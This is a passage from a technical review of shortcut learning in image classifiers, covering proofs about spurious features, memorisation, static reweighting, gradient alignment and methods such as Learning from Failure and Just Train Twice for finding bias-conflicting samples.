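Across all 14 settings, the largest gain was one percentage point, and results got slightly worse in ten. Zhao and colleagues note that the best penalty strength is hard to find and may differ widely between datasets. Tuning probably explains part of the gap. Pezeshki and colleagues chose their Colored MNIST hyperparameters with access to the test environment, and their CelebA variant had four hyperparameters to tune, two for each class. Their Colored MNIST also had many more conflicting images, at 10% to 20% of the training set, which makes shape more useful for fitting the training set.

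### A proof that the shortcut comes first

Linearised networks can't build new features during training, so results about them leave open whether bias-aligned samples also take over first in networks that can. In June 2026, LaBonte and Muthukumar settled this for one case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*.

Each input is a list of d entries, all +1 or −1. The true label is the *exclusive-or* (XOR) of the first two entries, $y = -x_1x_2$, which is +1 exactly when they differ. Neither entry alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability ρ. The remaining entries are noise. The shortcut is usually right but less accurate than XOR, so any advantage it has must come from its simplicity.

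LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, with the shortcut, a two-layer network's accuracy tends to 100% on aligned inputs and to 0% on conflicting ones after about log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together, with new samples in every batch. Their proof requires small initial weights, large batches and a bias ratio ρ that approaches 1 as d grows, with 1 − ρ shrinking faster than 1/log d. An earlier proof had shown that such a network learns XOR in about the same number of steps when there is no shortcut.

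The shortcut takes over very early, with most of the training run still to come. In an opening phase of order $\sqrt{\log(d)/d}\,/\eta$ steps, each neuron's shortcut weight comes to have the same sign as its output weight. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially for about $\log\log(d)/\eta$ steps, by the end of which the network's predictions on typical inputs copy $x_3$.

At this stage the shortcut has not yet slowed XOR's growth. Both grow at exponential rates of the same order, but at each step the shortcut also receives a constant push that is larger by a factor of about √d. The shortcut starts to interfere later, once the network is confident on the aligned inputs. The gradients from those inputs shrink exponentially with that confidence, and XOR almost stops growing, which is gradient starvation in a network that does learn features.

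The network has a better chance of learning XOR if ρ stays at a fixed value below 1. The shortcut weights then grow at a rate proportional to ρ minus the network's confidence on aligned inputs, so they stop growing when that confidence equals ρ. This is the same balance point as for the colour-only network on Colored MNIST. If the weights overshoot, the conflicting inputs push them back down, and the network has another chance to learn XOR. In simulations with d = 100 and ten neurons, several neurons learned XOR around step 500 when enough inputs conflicted, but other neurons kept the shortcut.

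For this later learning, LaBonte and Muthukumar have a proof only for an idealised single neuron. Its XOR weight grows at the rate

$$R = 2\rho(1-\rho)\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

which is 0.40 at ρ = 90% and 0.09 at ρ = 99%. Moving from the first ratio to the second therefore makes XOR take more than four times as long to overtake the shortcut.

### Why late balance does not repair the model

Every batch in the XOR model is new, so the network never trains on the same conflicting input twice, and memorising one would not help. Ordinary training, by contrast, repeats the same images hundreds of times.

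In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a network on inputs containing an intrinsic feature, a shortcut that was five times as strong and agreed with the label 90% of the time, and, in one version, random noise that differed from sample to sample. The network learned the shortcut first in both versions. Without the noise, it could lower the remaining loss only by using the intrinsic feature, and it then correctly classified new samples whose shortcut conflicted with the label. With the noise, it fit each conflicting sample by using that sample's own noise pattern. This brought the loss to zero, so the intrinsic feature was no longer needed.

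They also prove a version of this for linear models as the dataset grows. Training accuracy tends to 100% with or without sample-specific noise. Without the noise, the model ends up relying on the intrinsic feature alone. With enough noise dimensions and a strong enough shortcut, it predicts the shortcut's value on practically every new input, so it gets the conflicting ones wrong. The model can therefore recover in principle from an early takeover by the aligned samples, but memorisation makes the takeover permanent.

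Colored MNIST at ρ = 99% has about 6,000 images of each digit, of which about 60 conflict with the shortcut. Once the network is confident on the aligned images, it learns very little about shape from them, so it has to learn each digit's shape from about 60 examples. Equal gradient totals at that point may only mean that the network is memorising those examples. Zhao and colleagues likewise attribute the quick memorisation of conflicting samples to their small number.

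Relying on the shortcut can also leave a network with fewer samples to memorise. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) considers networks large enough to fit every training sample. If such a network uses the shortcut, it must memorise the samples that conflict with it. If it uses the intrinsic feature instead, it must memorise every sample, aligned or not, in which noise makes that feature misleading. For example, if 5% of samples conflict with the shortcut and the intrinsic feature is misleading in 10%, using the shortcut leaves half as many samples to memorise. In the paper's simulations, large models favoured the shortcut when it was less noisy than the intrinsic feature, even though both were equally easy to learn.

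Real networks also show evidence of memorisation. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much the prediction on each Waterbirds training image depended on having that image in the training set. After standard training, this dependence was higher for the conflicting groups. They then trained a network with a loss that emphasises images that a model predicts poorly when it has not trained on them. The dependence fell and became similar across groups, and worst-group accuracy rose from 66.4% to 88.1%. On CivilComments, the same method gained less than one point. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports "critical neurons" that strongly affect training performance on minority groups but hardly affect it on the majority, as expected if a network stored its exceptions separately from its general rule.

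### Where theory and real networks part

In both proofs, the model fails completely on conflicting inputs, but real networks come close to this only under some conditions. If networks given standard training classify nearly all aligned test images correctly, the unbiased accuracies that Zhao and colleagues report imply about 84% accuracy on conflicting images for Colored MNIST at ρ = 95%, and about 39% at ρ = 99.5%. These networks learned a good deal about shape despite the shortcut. On the second Corrupted CIFAR-10 set, at the same ρ of 99.5%, the same calculation gives about 8%. Objects are harder to recognise than digits, but the network architectures also differ, so this is only suggestive evidence that the relative difficulty of the two features matters.

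The XOR proof does not cover deeper networks, repeated data or several competing shortcuts, and its encouraging result for fixed ρ leaves out the memorisation that seems to trap real networks. Theories that assume small, smooth steps also can't explain the benefit that Barsbey and colleagues found in large learning rates.

It is also unclear whether a biased network fails to learn the intrinsic feature or learns it but makes little use of it. Pezeshki and colleagues describe predictive features that the network fails to discover. LaBonte and Muthukumar found the intrinsic and shortcut features in separate neurons when enough samples conflicted with the shortcut, and they see this as support for Deep Feature Reweighting, a method that retrains only the last layer on balanced data. Such a repair can come after training if the network has already learned the intrinsic feature, but if gradient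 starvation prevented that, the balance between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples has to change while the network is still learning its features.

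## How does gradient alignment rebalance training, and how well does it work?

The simplest way to change that balance is *static reweighting*, which gives every bias-aligned sample the same small weight throughout training. Gradient alignment starts from nearly the same weight but recalculates it for every mini-batch. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the two methods peaked within about four points of each other in most comparisons. They differed more later in training, when static reweighting lost much of its gain and gradient alignment kept most of it.

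### Static reweighting

Let $N_A$ and $N_K$ be the numbers of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples in the whole training set. Static reweighting minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{static}} = \frac{N_K}{\gamma N_A}\sum_{i \in A} \ell_i + \sum_{j \in K} \ell_j$$

where γ is a positive number that the user chooses. At γ = 1 the two kinds of sample have the same total weight, and a larger γ favours the conflicting ones. Colored MNIST at ρ = 98% has 58,800 aligned images and 1,200 conflicting ones, so at γ = 1 each aligned image counts for 1/49 of a conflicting one.

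With these weights, unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST rose sharply in the first few epochs and then declined for the rest of training. Using the true bias labels, Zhao and colleagues measured 87.9% at the best epoch and 79.2% at the last. They report that changing γ did not reverse the decline. At ρ = 99.5%, static reweighting finished at 51.8%, not far above the 43.2% of standard training.

The gradient totals suggest why. Early on, aligned and conflicting images contributed much closer amounts of gradient than under standard training, and the network could learn from both. But there are few conflicting images, and their high weights push the network to memorise them. Once it has, their gradients almost vanish while their weights stay the same. The aligned images then supply most of the remaining gradient, and the network gradually goes back to relying on colour.

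### Why fixed weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already found that fixed weights lose their effect as large networks train. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights clearly shifted the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings produced the same label, close to the 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting point. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases.

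The shape of the cross-entropy loss helps to explain this. Call the lead of the true class over its rival the margin, m. With two classes and a large margin, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so multiplying it by a weight w gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

A weight of 49 therefore has the same effect as increasing the required margin by log 49, or about 3.9. A network that can fit every training sample keeps increasing its margins, so a fixed difference of 3.9 matters less and less. In a linear classifier, the boundary eventually approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends on where the samples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally analyzes this effect, including in deep networks.

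If the loss instead falls with the margin $m$ like $m^{-\alpha}$, a weight $w$ multiplies the required margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$ rather than adding a constant to it, so the weight still has an effect as margins grow. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that losses with such polynomial tails respond better to weights, even in models that fit all their training data.

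None of this explains why fixed weights help at the start. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026), by a separate team from the one behind gradient alignment, studies that question for rare classes rather than shortcuts. It analyzes a simplified network that learns its features freely and uses a squared loss. If common classes have R times as many samples as rare ones, the network under standard training learns to separate the common classes from each other about √R times sooner than the rare ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency make the learning times equal. The network ends up with the same outputs with or without these weights, since it can fit every label exactly.

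The early part of this also appeared in a small convolutional network trained on two digit classes with 100 images each and two with 10. Standard training separated the common digits by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With reweighting, all the distinctions improved together by about step 70.

When the training data contain shortcuts, larger networks can make the fading worse. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* reports results for networks of increasing width trained on CelebA with fixed group weights. The narrowest network could not fit all the training images, and its test error on the worst group was 25.6%. The widest networks fitted every training image and had worst-group test errors above 60%.

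Strong regularisation, meaning anything that stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly, can preserve the effect of fixed weights. Sagawa and colleagues tuned an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's parameters small, and when to stop training. They balanced the groups by sampling each equally often, which has the same average effect as weighting. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. It fell slightly, from 66.4% to 64.8%, on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words serve as a shortcut for contradiction. But choosing the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy requires group labels. Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 penalties restored some of the weights' influence, while dropout, another common regulariser, did not. They point out that how much the weights matter then depends on the strength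 of the penalty, which the theory of weighting does not specify.

Pretrained networks have the same problem. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes but not the groups while fine-tuning. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed over long training runs, whether they weighted the loss or sampled the rarer class more often. They suspect overfitting to the small group inside the rarer class, such as blond men, and report that well-tuned early stopping appears to limit the drop. Their CelebA runs were about three times as long as usual, so the drop may be smaller on a standard schedule.

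Discarding aligned samples avoids the fading. In *An Investigation*, large CelebA networks trained on equal-sized groups had a worst-group error of 15.1%, well below the best result with fixed weights, but they used only 3.4% of the training images. Gradient alignment is an attempt to keep all the data and adjust the weights instead.

### An earlier use of gradient balance

The idea of setting weights from gradients rather than counts came from object detection, where some categories have thousands of examples and others only a few. *Equalization Loss v2* (Tan, Lu and colleagues, 2020) treats each category as a separate yes-or-no classifier. Objects in the category push its score up and everything else pushes it down, so for a rare category the downward pushes overwhelm the upward ones.

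Tan and colleagues argue that the ratio of sample counts is a poor measure of this imbalance, because a great many easy negatives can contribute less gradient than a few hard positives. They instead add up the sizes of the upward and downward logit gradients over the whole of training so far and use the ratio $g_j$ of the two sums for category j. The weights are

$$q_j = 1 + \alpha\,(1 - f(g_j)), \qquad d_j = f(g_j), \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-12(x-0.8)}}$$

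for the upward and downward gradients respectively, with α = 4. When $g_j$ is near 0, the upward gradients count almost five times and the downward ones hardly at all. When $g_j$ is 1, the weights are about 1.33 and 0.92, so the method mostly leaves the category alone.

On LVIS, a detection dataset with 1,203 categories, average precision rose from 16.1 to 23.7 overall and from 0 to 14.9 on categories with at most ten training images. An extra output that separates objects from background accounts for 2.0 points of the overall gain. A count-based method that repeats images containing rare categories reached 22.2 overall and 11.5 on the rare categories, so the advantage of using gradients was modest. *The Equalization Losses* (2022) applies the same indicator to image classification and segmentation as well as detection.

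Gradient alignment differs from this in two ways that matter for shortcuts. It balances bias-aligned against bias-conflicting samples, which usually aren't labelled as such. It also uses only the gradients in the current batch, so it can respond as soon as the network starts to memorise.

### The algorithm

For each mini-batch, the network first computes the probability p of the true label for every sample, as it would in standard training. The algorithm then sorts the samples into aligned and conflicting, using bias labels or an estimate from auxiliary biased models, and adds up their gradient contributions. With the totals $G_A$ and $G_K$ as before, the weight for the aligned samples is

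$$r = \frac{G_K}{\gamma\, G_A} = \frac{\sum_{j \in K}(1-p_j)}{\gamma \sum_{i \in A}(1-p_i)}$$

and the loss for that batch is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = r\sum_{i \in A}\ell_i + \sum_{j \in K}\ell_j$$

The weight r has to count as a constant when the computer differentiates this loss, or the balance would no longer hold. Multiplying every aligned loss by r also multiplies every aligned gradient by r, so the aligned total becomes

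$$r\,G_A = \frac{G_K}{\gamma}$$

At γ = 1 the weighted totals are equal. At γ = 1.6, which Zhao and colleagues used for the ten-class datasets, the conflicting total is always 1.6 times the weighted aligned total.

Gradient alignment adds negligible computation. Each batch still needs one forward and one backward pass, plus two short sums and a division. All classes share the same r because a batch with only a handful of conflicting samples has too few to estimate a separate ratio for every class.

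The relation to static reweighting is easier to see with the sums written as averages. If the batch has $B_A$ aligned and $B_K$ conflicting samples, then

$$r = \frac{B_K}{\gamma B_A}\cdot\frac{\text{average of } (1-p) \text{ over } K}{\text{average of } (1-p) \text{ over } A}$$

The left fraction is the static weight computed for this batch, and the right fraction corrects that weight for how well the network currently fits each kind of sample.

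### One batch at different stages

The table compares the two methods on the earlier batch of 251 aligned and 5 conflicting images, with γ = 1.6, for five possible states of the network. The static weight, computed over the whole dataset, is 1,200 / (1.6 × 58,800), or 0.0128.

| State of the network | p, aligned | p, conflicting | Aligned total | Conflicting total | Aligned total × static weight | r | Aligned total × r |
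|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.10 | 0.10 | 451.8 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 0.0125 | 5.6 |
| Starting to learn shape | 0.70 | 0.50 | 150.6 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.021 | 3.1 |
| Conflicting images memorised | 0.99 | 0.999 | 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.0012 | 0.006 |
| Only colour learned | 0.98 | 0.002 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 6.2 |
| Overconfident in colour | 0.99 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.064 | 1.24 | 6.2 |

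Before training, all images have the same p, so r equals the static weight. The difference between 0.0125 and 0.0128 comes from rounding the batch to whole images.

The methods start to differ once the network has memorised the five conflicting images. With static weights, the network can easily fit these images better than the aligned ones, because each counts about 78 times as much. The weighted aligned total is then more than six times the conflicting total, as the third row shows, and using colour becomes the easiest way to reduce the remaining loss. Gradient alignment cuts the aligned weight by a factor of ten, which prevents the aligned images from dominating training.

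This shrinks the gradients of both the aligned and the memorised images, so the network moves less from what it has already learned, but it does not prevent the memorisation. The effect resembles early stopping, although Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, partly cancels it by scaling its steps according to the recent size of the gradients.

In the last two rows, gradient alignment corrects less strongly than static reweighting. For a network that has learned only colour, r is about fifty times the static weight. If the network becomes overconfident in colour, r exceeds 1, and the aligned images count for more than in standard training. The conflicting images still contribute more in total, but their advantage would be far larger under static reweighting. Gradient alignment is therefore better suited to keeping a network balanced than to correcting one that is already biased.

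A batch with no conflicting images gives r = 0, so the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from it, although Adam may still move the parameters slightly because it carries over part of its previous steps. With batches of 256, this should happen in about 0.6% of batches at ρ = 98%, 8% at 99% and 28% at 99.5%. Static reweighting would use the aligned images in those batches to train the network further on colour.

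### Choosing γ

Zhao and colleagues varied γ on Colored MNIST at ρ = 98% and found that results changed little for values between 1.0 and 2.0. They set γ to 1.6 for every bias ratio of Colored MNIST and both Corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, and to 1.0 for their versions of Waterbirds and CelebA.

Colour is still informative at these values. At the start of training, aligned images carry a share 1/(1 + γ) of the total weight. At γ = 1.6 this share is 38%, so 38% of red images, by weight, are 0s, compared with 10% if colour and digit were independent. Removing the correlation entirely would require γ = 9 with ten classes, but only γ = 1.0 with two. The ten-class experiments show that a network can learn a good deal about shape while colour remains fairly informative, as long as the conflicting images keep influencing training.

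### Accuracy at the best and last epochs

Zhao and colleagues used a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 100 units for Colored MNIST and ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, for Corrupted CIFAR-10. They trained both for 200 epochs. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs. They used the same network and training schedule for every method on a given dataset and averaged each result over three runs.

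The table gives unbiased accuracy when neither method has bias labels and both use the same estimated groups. The datasets in the first three rows have ρ = 98%.

| Dataset | Standard, last | Static, best | Static, last | Gradient alignment, best | Gradient alignment, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 73.5% | 88.6% | 79.6% | 89.5% | 88.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first set | 27.7% | 47.5% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 50.8% |
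| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second set | 25.3% | 53.2% | 48.8% | 57.0% | 55.4% |
| Waterbirds, modified | 75.7% | 82.7% | 77.2% | 86.1% | 85.5% |
| CelebA, modified | 71.0% | 88.3% | 80.5% | 89.5% | 87.4% |

Balancing the two kinds of sample, even with fixed weights, provides most of the improvement at the best epoch. On Colored MNIST, static reweighting is 0.9 points behind gradient alignment at its best epoch, but 9.3 points behind at the end of training. On Waterbirds, static reweighting's final accuracy is hardly better than that of standard training. Zhao and colleagues call static reweighting an important baseline that some studies overlook.

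The last-epoch comparison matters more when the bias is unknown. On Colored MNIST, gradient alignment's last-epoch lead grows as conflicting samples become scarcer. With true bias labels at ρ = 99.5%, gradient alignment finished at 77.7% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for static reweighting.

Gradient alignment is less stable in some settings than in others. With true labels on the first Corrupted CIFAR-10 set at ρ = 98%, it lost 2.9 points between the best and last epochs, nearly as much as the 3.6 points that static reweighting lost. It still finished ahead, at 49.9% against 45.3%.

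These experiments test static reweighting in the setting that suits it least, a long training run with no regularisation tuned for it. Sagawa and colleagues showed how much static reweighting can gain from a strong L2 penalty and a well-chosen stopping point. The results therefore support gradient alignment as a way to avoid that tuning, but they do not establish that it would beat carefully tuned static reweighting.

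Methods that weight each sample by its own difficulty also did worse. *Focal loss*, which reduces the weight of samples that the network already classifies confidently, finished at 75.2% on Colored MNIST at ρ = 98%. A method that takes fixed weights from a biased model's predictions peaked at 87.5% and finished at 81.7%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such results to the methods' lack of information about the rest of the batch. Weighting samples one at a time can raise the weight of difficult images, but it can't ensure that the two totals stay in proportion.

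### Where other methods did better

Gradient alignment performed clearly worse than *product-of-experts* training on the first Corrupted CIFAR-10 set at ρ = 99.5%. Product-of-experts training reached 42.7% at the best epoch and 39.4% at the last, compared with 35.0% and 34.3% for gradient alignment with estimated groups. Product-of-experts training multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of a biased model. On an aligned image, the biased model is already confident and correct, so the main model gains little from learning the shortcut as well.

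On the second set at the same ratio, product-of-experts scored higher at the best epoch (42.4% vs. 41.8%), though the difference was well within the variation between runs, and lower at the last epoch (39.6% vs. 40.5%). It also scored higher on the first set at ρ = 99% (45.6% vs. 42.6%), but that lead was gone by the last epoch. It did poorly on easier problems. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 98%, it reached only 75.4%, less than two points above standard training.

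At ρ = 99.5%, Corrupted CIFAR-10 has only 250 conflicting images, or about 25 per class. Reweighting can increase their influence but can't add variety. This may be why gradient alignment falls behind in this setting, especially since it gives the aligned samples so little weight.

### Fairness scores

Zhao and colleagues also report two fairness scores for the two-class datasets. *Demographic parity* compares how often the model predicts a class for each value of the shortcut, for example how often it predicts "blond" for men and for women. *Equality of odds* makes the same comparison separately for blond and non-blond people, then averages the two results. Both scores are 1 minus the difference in rates, so 1 is the best score.

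| Method | Waterbirds, parity | Waterbirds, odds | CelebA, parity | CelebA, odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Nam and colleagues' method | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Static reweighting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Gradient alignment | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

If a shortcut helps on aligned images and hurts on conflicting ones, equality of odds is 1 minus the accuracy gap between them. Combined with the last-epoch accuracies, the Waterbirds scores imply that standard training was right on about 97% of aligned test images and 54% of conflicting ones, while gradient alignment was right on about 86% of each. Gradient alignment therefore improved accuracy on conflicting images but considerably reduced it on images whose background matches the bird, where the shortcut had helped the standard network.

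On CelebA, the method of Nam and colleagues had better demographic parity than gradient alignment, but gradient alignment did much better on equality of odds. Demographic parity is a weaker guide here because, unlike equality of odds, it ignores the true hair colour. Blond hair is more common among the women in CelebA than among the men, so even a perfect classifier would score below 1 on demographic parity, while a classifier that gave everyone the same label would score 1.

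### Does the order of training matter?

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the balance has to hold throughout training. They split 200 epochs on Colored MNIST at ρ = 98% into halves and varied what the network learned from in each half.

| Epochs 1–100 | Epochs 101–200 | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Standard training | 73.6% |
| Aligned images only | Gradient alignment | 80.9% |
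| Conflicting images only | Gradient alignment | 87.5% |
| Gradient alignment | Gradient alignment | 89.1% |

A network that spent the first half of training on the 58,800 aligned images never caught up, even after 100 epochs of balanced training. The network that began with only 1,200 conflicting images did much better. Colour helps little on those images because a red one can be any digit except 0, so the network had to learn shape or memorise the images.

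This agrees with the theory that an early shortcut is hard to undo, and with the small correction that gradient alignment gives to a network that already relies on colour. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't include a network that switches from aligned images to static reweighting. It also covers only one dataset and one bias ratio. Still, it is direct evidence against the common recommendation in *curriculum learning* to train on easy samples first, when those samples are easy because of a shortcut.

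### Adding self-supervised tasks

Gradient alignment makes little use of the aligned images, which are nearly all of the data. *Self-supervised* tasks can train the model on these images without rewarding the shortcut. The answers to these tasks come from the images themselves, so the tasks don't need class labels.

For Corrupted CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the rotation alongside its main task. Recognising the parts of a horse helps the network predict the rotation much more than detecting fog does. For Waterbirds, they used *dense contrastive learning*, which trains the network to give matching regions similar features across two differently cropped or flipped views of a photograph, while keeping those features distinct from those of regions in other photographs.

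The gains were largest where gradient alignment had been weakest. These are unbiased accuracies at the last epoch with estimated groups:

| Dataset | ρ | Gradient alignment | With self-supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first set | 95% | 59.6% | 63.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first set | 98% | 50.8% | 55.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first set | 99.5% | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second set | 98% | 55.4% | 59.0% |
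| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second set | 99.5% | 40.5% | 48.6% |
| Waterbirds, modified | 95% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

On the first set at ρ = 99.5%, the combination scored about five points higher than product-of-experts training, although product-of-experts did not have the extra task. Giving the combination true bias labels made little difference (it reached 45.6%). The shortage of varied conflicting images therefore seems to have been a bigger problem at this ratio than errors in identifying them.

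Self-supervision also raised the accuracy of standard training, from 27.7% to 38.5% on the first set at ρ = 98%. That is still far below the 50.8% that gradient alignment reached without self-supervision, so richer features did not remove the need to rebalance the samples. The extra tasks add computation during training but not when the finished network is used.

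## How are bias-conflicting samples found when nobody has labelled the bias?

Gradient alignment requires knowing which samples conflict with the shortcut. Without bias labels, the usual approach is to train a second network, called an *auxiliary biased model*, that relies on the shortcut, and to treat the training samples it gets wrong as bias-conflicting. Keeping that network biased is hard, because with enough training it also fits the conflicting samples.

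The usual *bias-conflicting score* is

$$s(x,y) = 1 - p_B(y|x)$$

where $p_B$ is the probability that the biased model gives to the true label. This is half the gradient contribution, 2 − 2p, measured on the auxiliary model instead of the main one. Gradient alignment therefore uses the same quantity twice, once on a biased network to sort the samples and once on the main network to set their weights.

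A network trained in the standard way makes a poor auxiliary model. Zhao and colleagues ranked training samples by such a network's score and measured the *average precision*, which is high when the real conflicting samples rank near the top. Average precision was 27.0% on Colored MNIST at ρ = 98% and 13.3% on their version of CelebA. A random ranking would get about 2% and 1%, so the score carries some information, but memorisation has hidden most of it.

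### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues make the auxiliary model more biased by changing its loss. Their method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side, and the biased one minimises *generalised cross-entropy*:

$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to p is −1/p, and the derivative of GCE is $-p^{q-1}$, which is $p^q$ times as large. By the chain rule, the same factor applies to the gradient of every parameter:

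$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{GCE} = p^q\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{CE}$$

A sample's gradient contribution therefore becomes $p^q(2-2p)$, which is small both for samples the network gets badly wrong and for those it has already learned. In the earlier batch of 251 aligned and 5 conflicting images, if a network relies only on colour with 98% confidence, the aligned and conflicting gradient totals are both 10.0 under cross-entropy. With q = 0.5, the aligned total falls only to 9.9, but the conflicting total falls to 0.5. The best confidence for a network that uses only colour rises from 98% to about 99.995%.

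*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) explains that generalised cross-entropy (GCE) began as a remedy for noisy labels, because it fits the easy, clean samples first and memorises the mislabelled ones slowly. The same tendency makes a network learn an easy shortcut. In that paper's X-ray data, the source of an image correlated with whether the patient had pneumonia. A standard network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned the source, while one trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of using the patient's condition.

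The main network in Learning from Failure uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each sample weighted by its *relative difficulty*:

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}_B(x)}{\text{CE}_B(x)+\text{CE}_D(x)}$$

where B is the biased network and D the main, debiased one. Suppose the biased network gives the true label of a red 0 a probability of 0.99 and the main network gives it 0.7. The weight is then 0.03. For a green 0 with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, it is 0.87.

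Learning from Failure depends on amplifying the bias of its biased network. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 99%, it reached 74.0% unbiased accuracy. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy fell to 49.9%, no better than standard training. On the first Corrupted CIFAR-10 set, the same change lowered accuracy from 41.4% to 25.2%. The cross-entropy network had partly learned the digits or objects, so its errors no longer identified the conflicting samples.

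The weights also change during training. Once the main network fits a red 0 as well as the biased network does, that image's weight rises from 0.03 to 0.5. This may help explain why the method's accuracy fell from 86.7% at its best epoch to 75.1% at the last in Zhao and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST at ρ = 98%.

If the shortcut is harder to learn than the intrinsic feature, a detector based on training errors will find few bias-conflicting samples, but there is also little to correct.

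### Just Train Twice

A simpler way to find bias-conflicting samples is to stop training before the network memorises them. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a standard network for a limited number of epochs and collect every training sample the network misclassifies, which they call the *error set*. They then train a new network on the same data with the error set repeated. For Waterbirds, they stopped the first network after 60 epochs and repeated each error 100 times; for CelebA, they used one epoch and 50 repeats.

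The table gives worst-group accuracies from their experiments. *Group DRO*, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, needs group labels for all the training data and minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

| Dataset | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
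| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

These gains do not all come from finding bias-conflicting samples. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. Liu and colleagues' over-representation figures for each group imply that about 27% of the set were landbirds on water and just over half were waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned. Liu and colleagues suggest that waterbirds on water were included because waterbirds are only 23% of the training images, which makes the whole class difficult for the early network.

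Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so these apparent mistakes helped. When Liu and colleagues used the group labels to repeat only the true bias-conflicting images, worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA. On CivilComments, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, while non-toxic comments were rare in it. Just Train Twice was therefore correcting class imbalance as well as the shortcut, and on CivilComments it may have done little else. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone does about as well as group DRO there.

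Just Train Twice also depends on group labels in the validation set to choose its settings. On Waterbirds it worked well when the first network stopped after 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. When Liu and colleagues chose all settings by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure fell further, to 44.1% and 24.4%. However, Just Train Twice needed only 119 labelled validation images to keep worst-group accuracy at 86.9% on Waterbirds, but with half as many it dropped to 76.0%.

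Updating the error set too often during the second round of training reduced worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, it was 88.6% when Liu and colleagues recomputed the errors every 50 epochs and 77.1% when they did so every 10. As the second network improves, its errors become less informative about the shortcut. Gradient alignment avoids this problem because it sorts the samples once, using separate networks, and afterwards changes only their weights.

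### Two networks that check each other

Zhao and colleagues combine a stricter form of bias amplification with a score that doesn't depend on when training stops. They train two auxiliary networks that have the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each sample in a batch, both networks compute the probability of the true label, and a network counts as confident if that probability is above a threshold η. The update depends on which of them is confident:

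| Network A | Network B | Update to A | Update to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Confident | Lower the loss | Lower the loss |
| Confident | Not confident | Raise the loss | None |
| Not confident | Confident | None | Raise the loss |
| Not confident | Not confident | None | None |

*Peer-picking*, as Zhao and colleagues call it, compares two networks' confidence on each sample. If both are confident, the sample is probably bias-aligned, and both train on it as usual. If neither is confident, the sample may be bias-conflicting, and both skip it. If only one is confident, that network has probably memorised a bias-conflicting sample, and a step of *gradient ascent* undoes this. The method works to the extent that networks with different starting points memorise different bias-conflicting samples.

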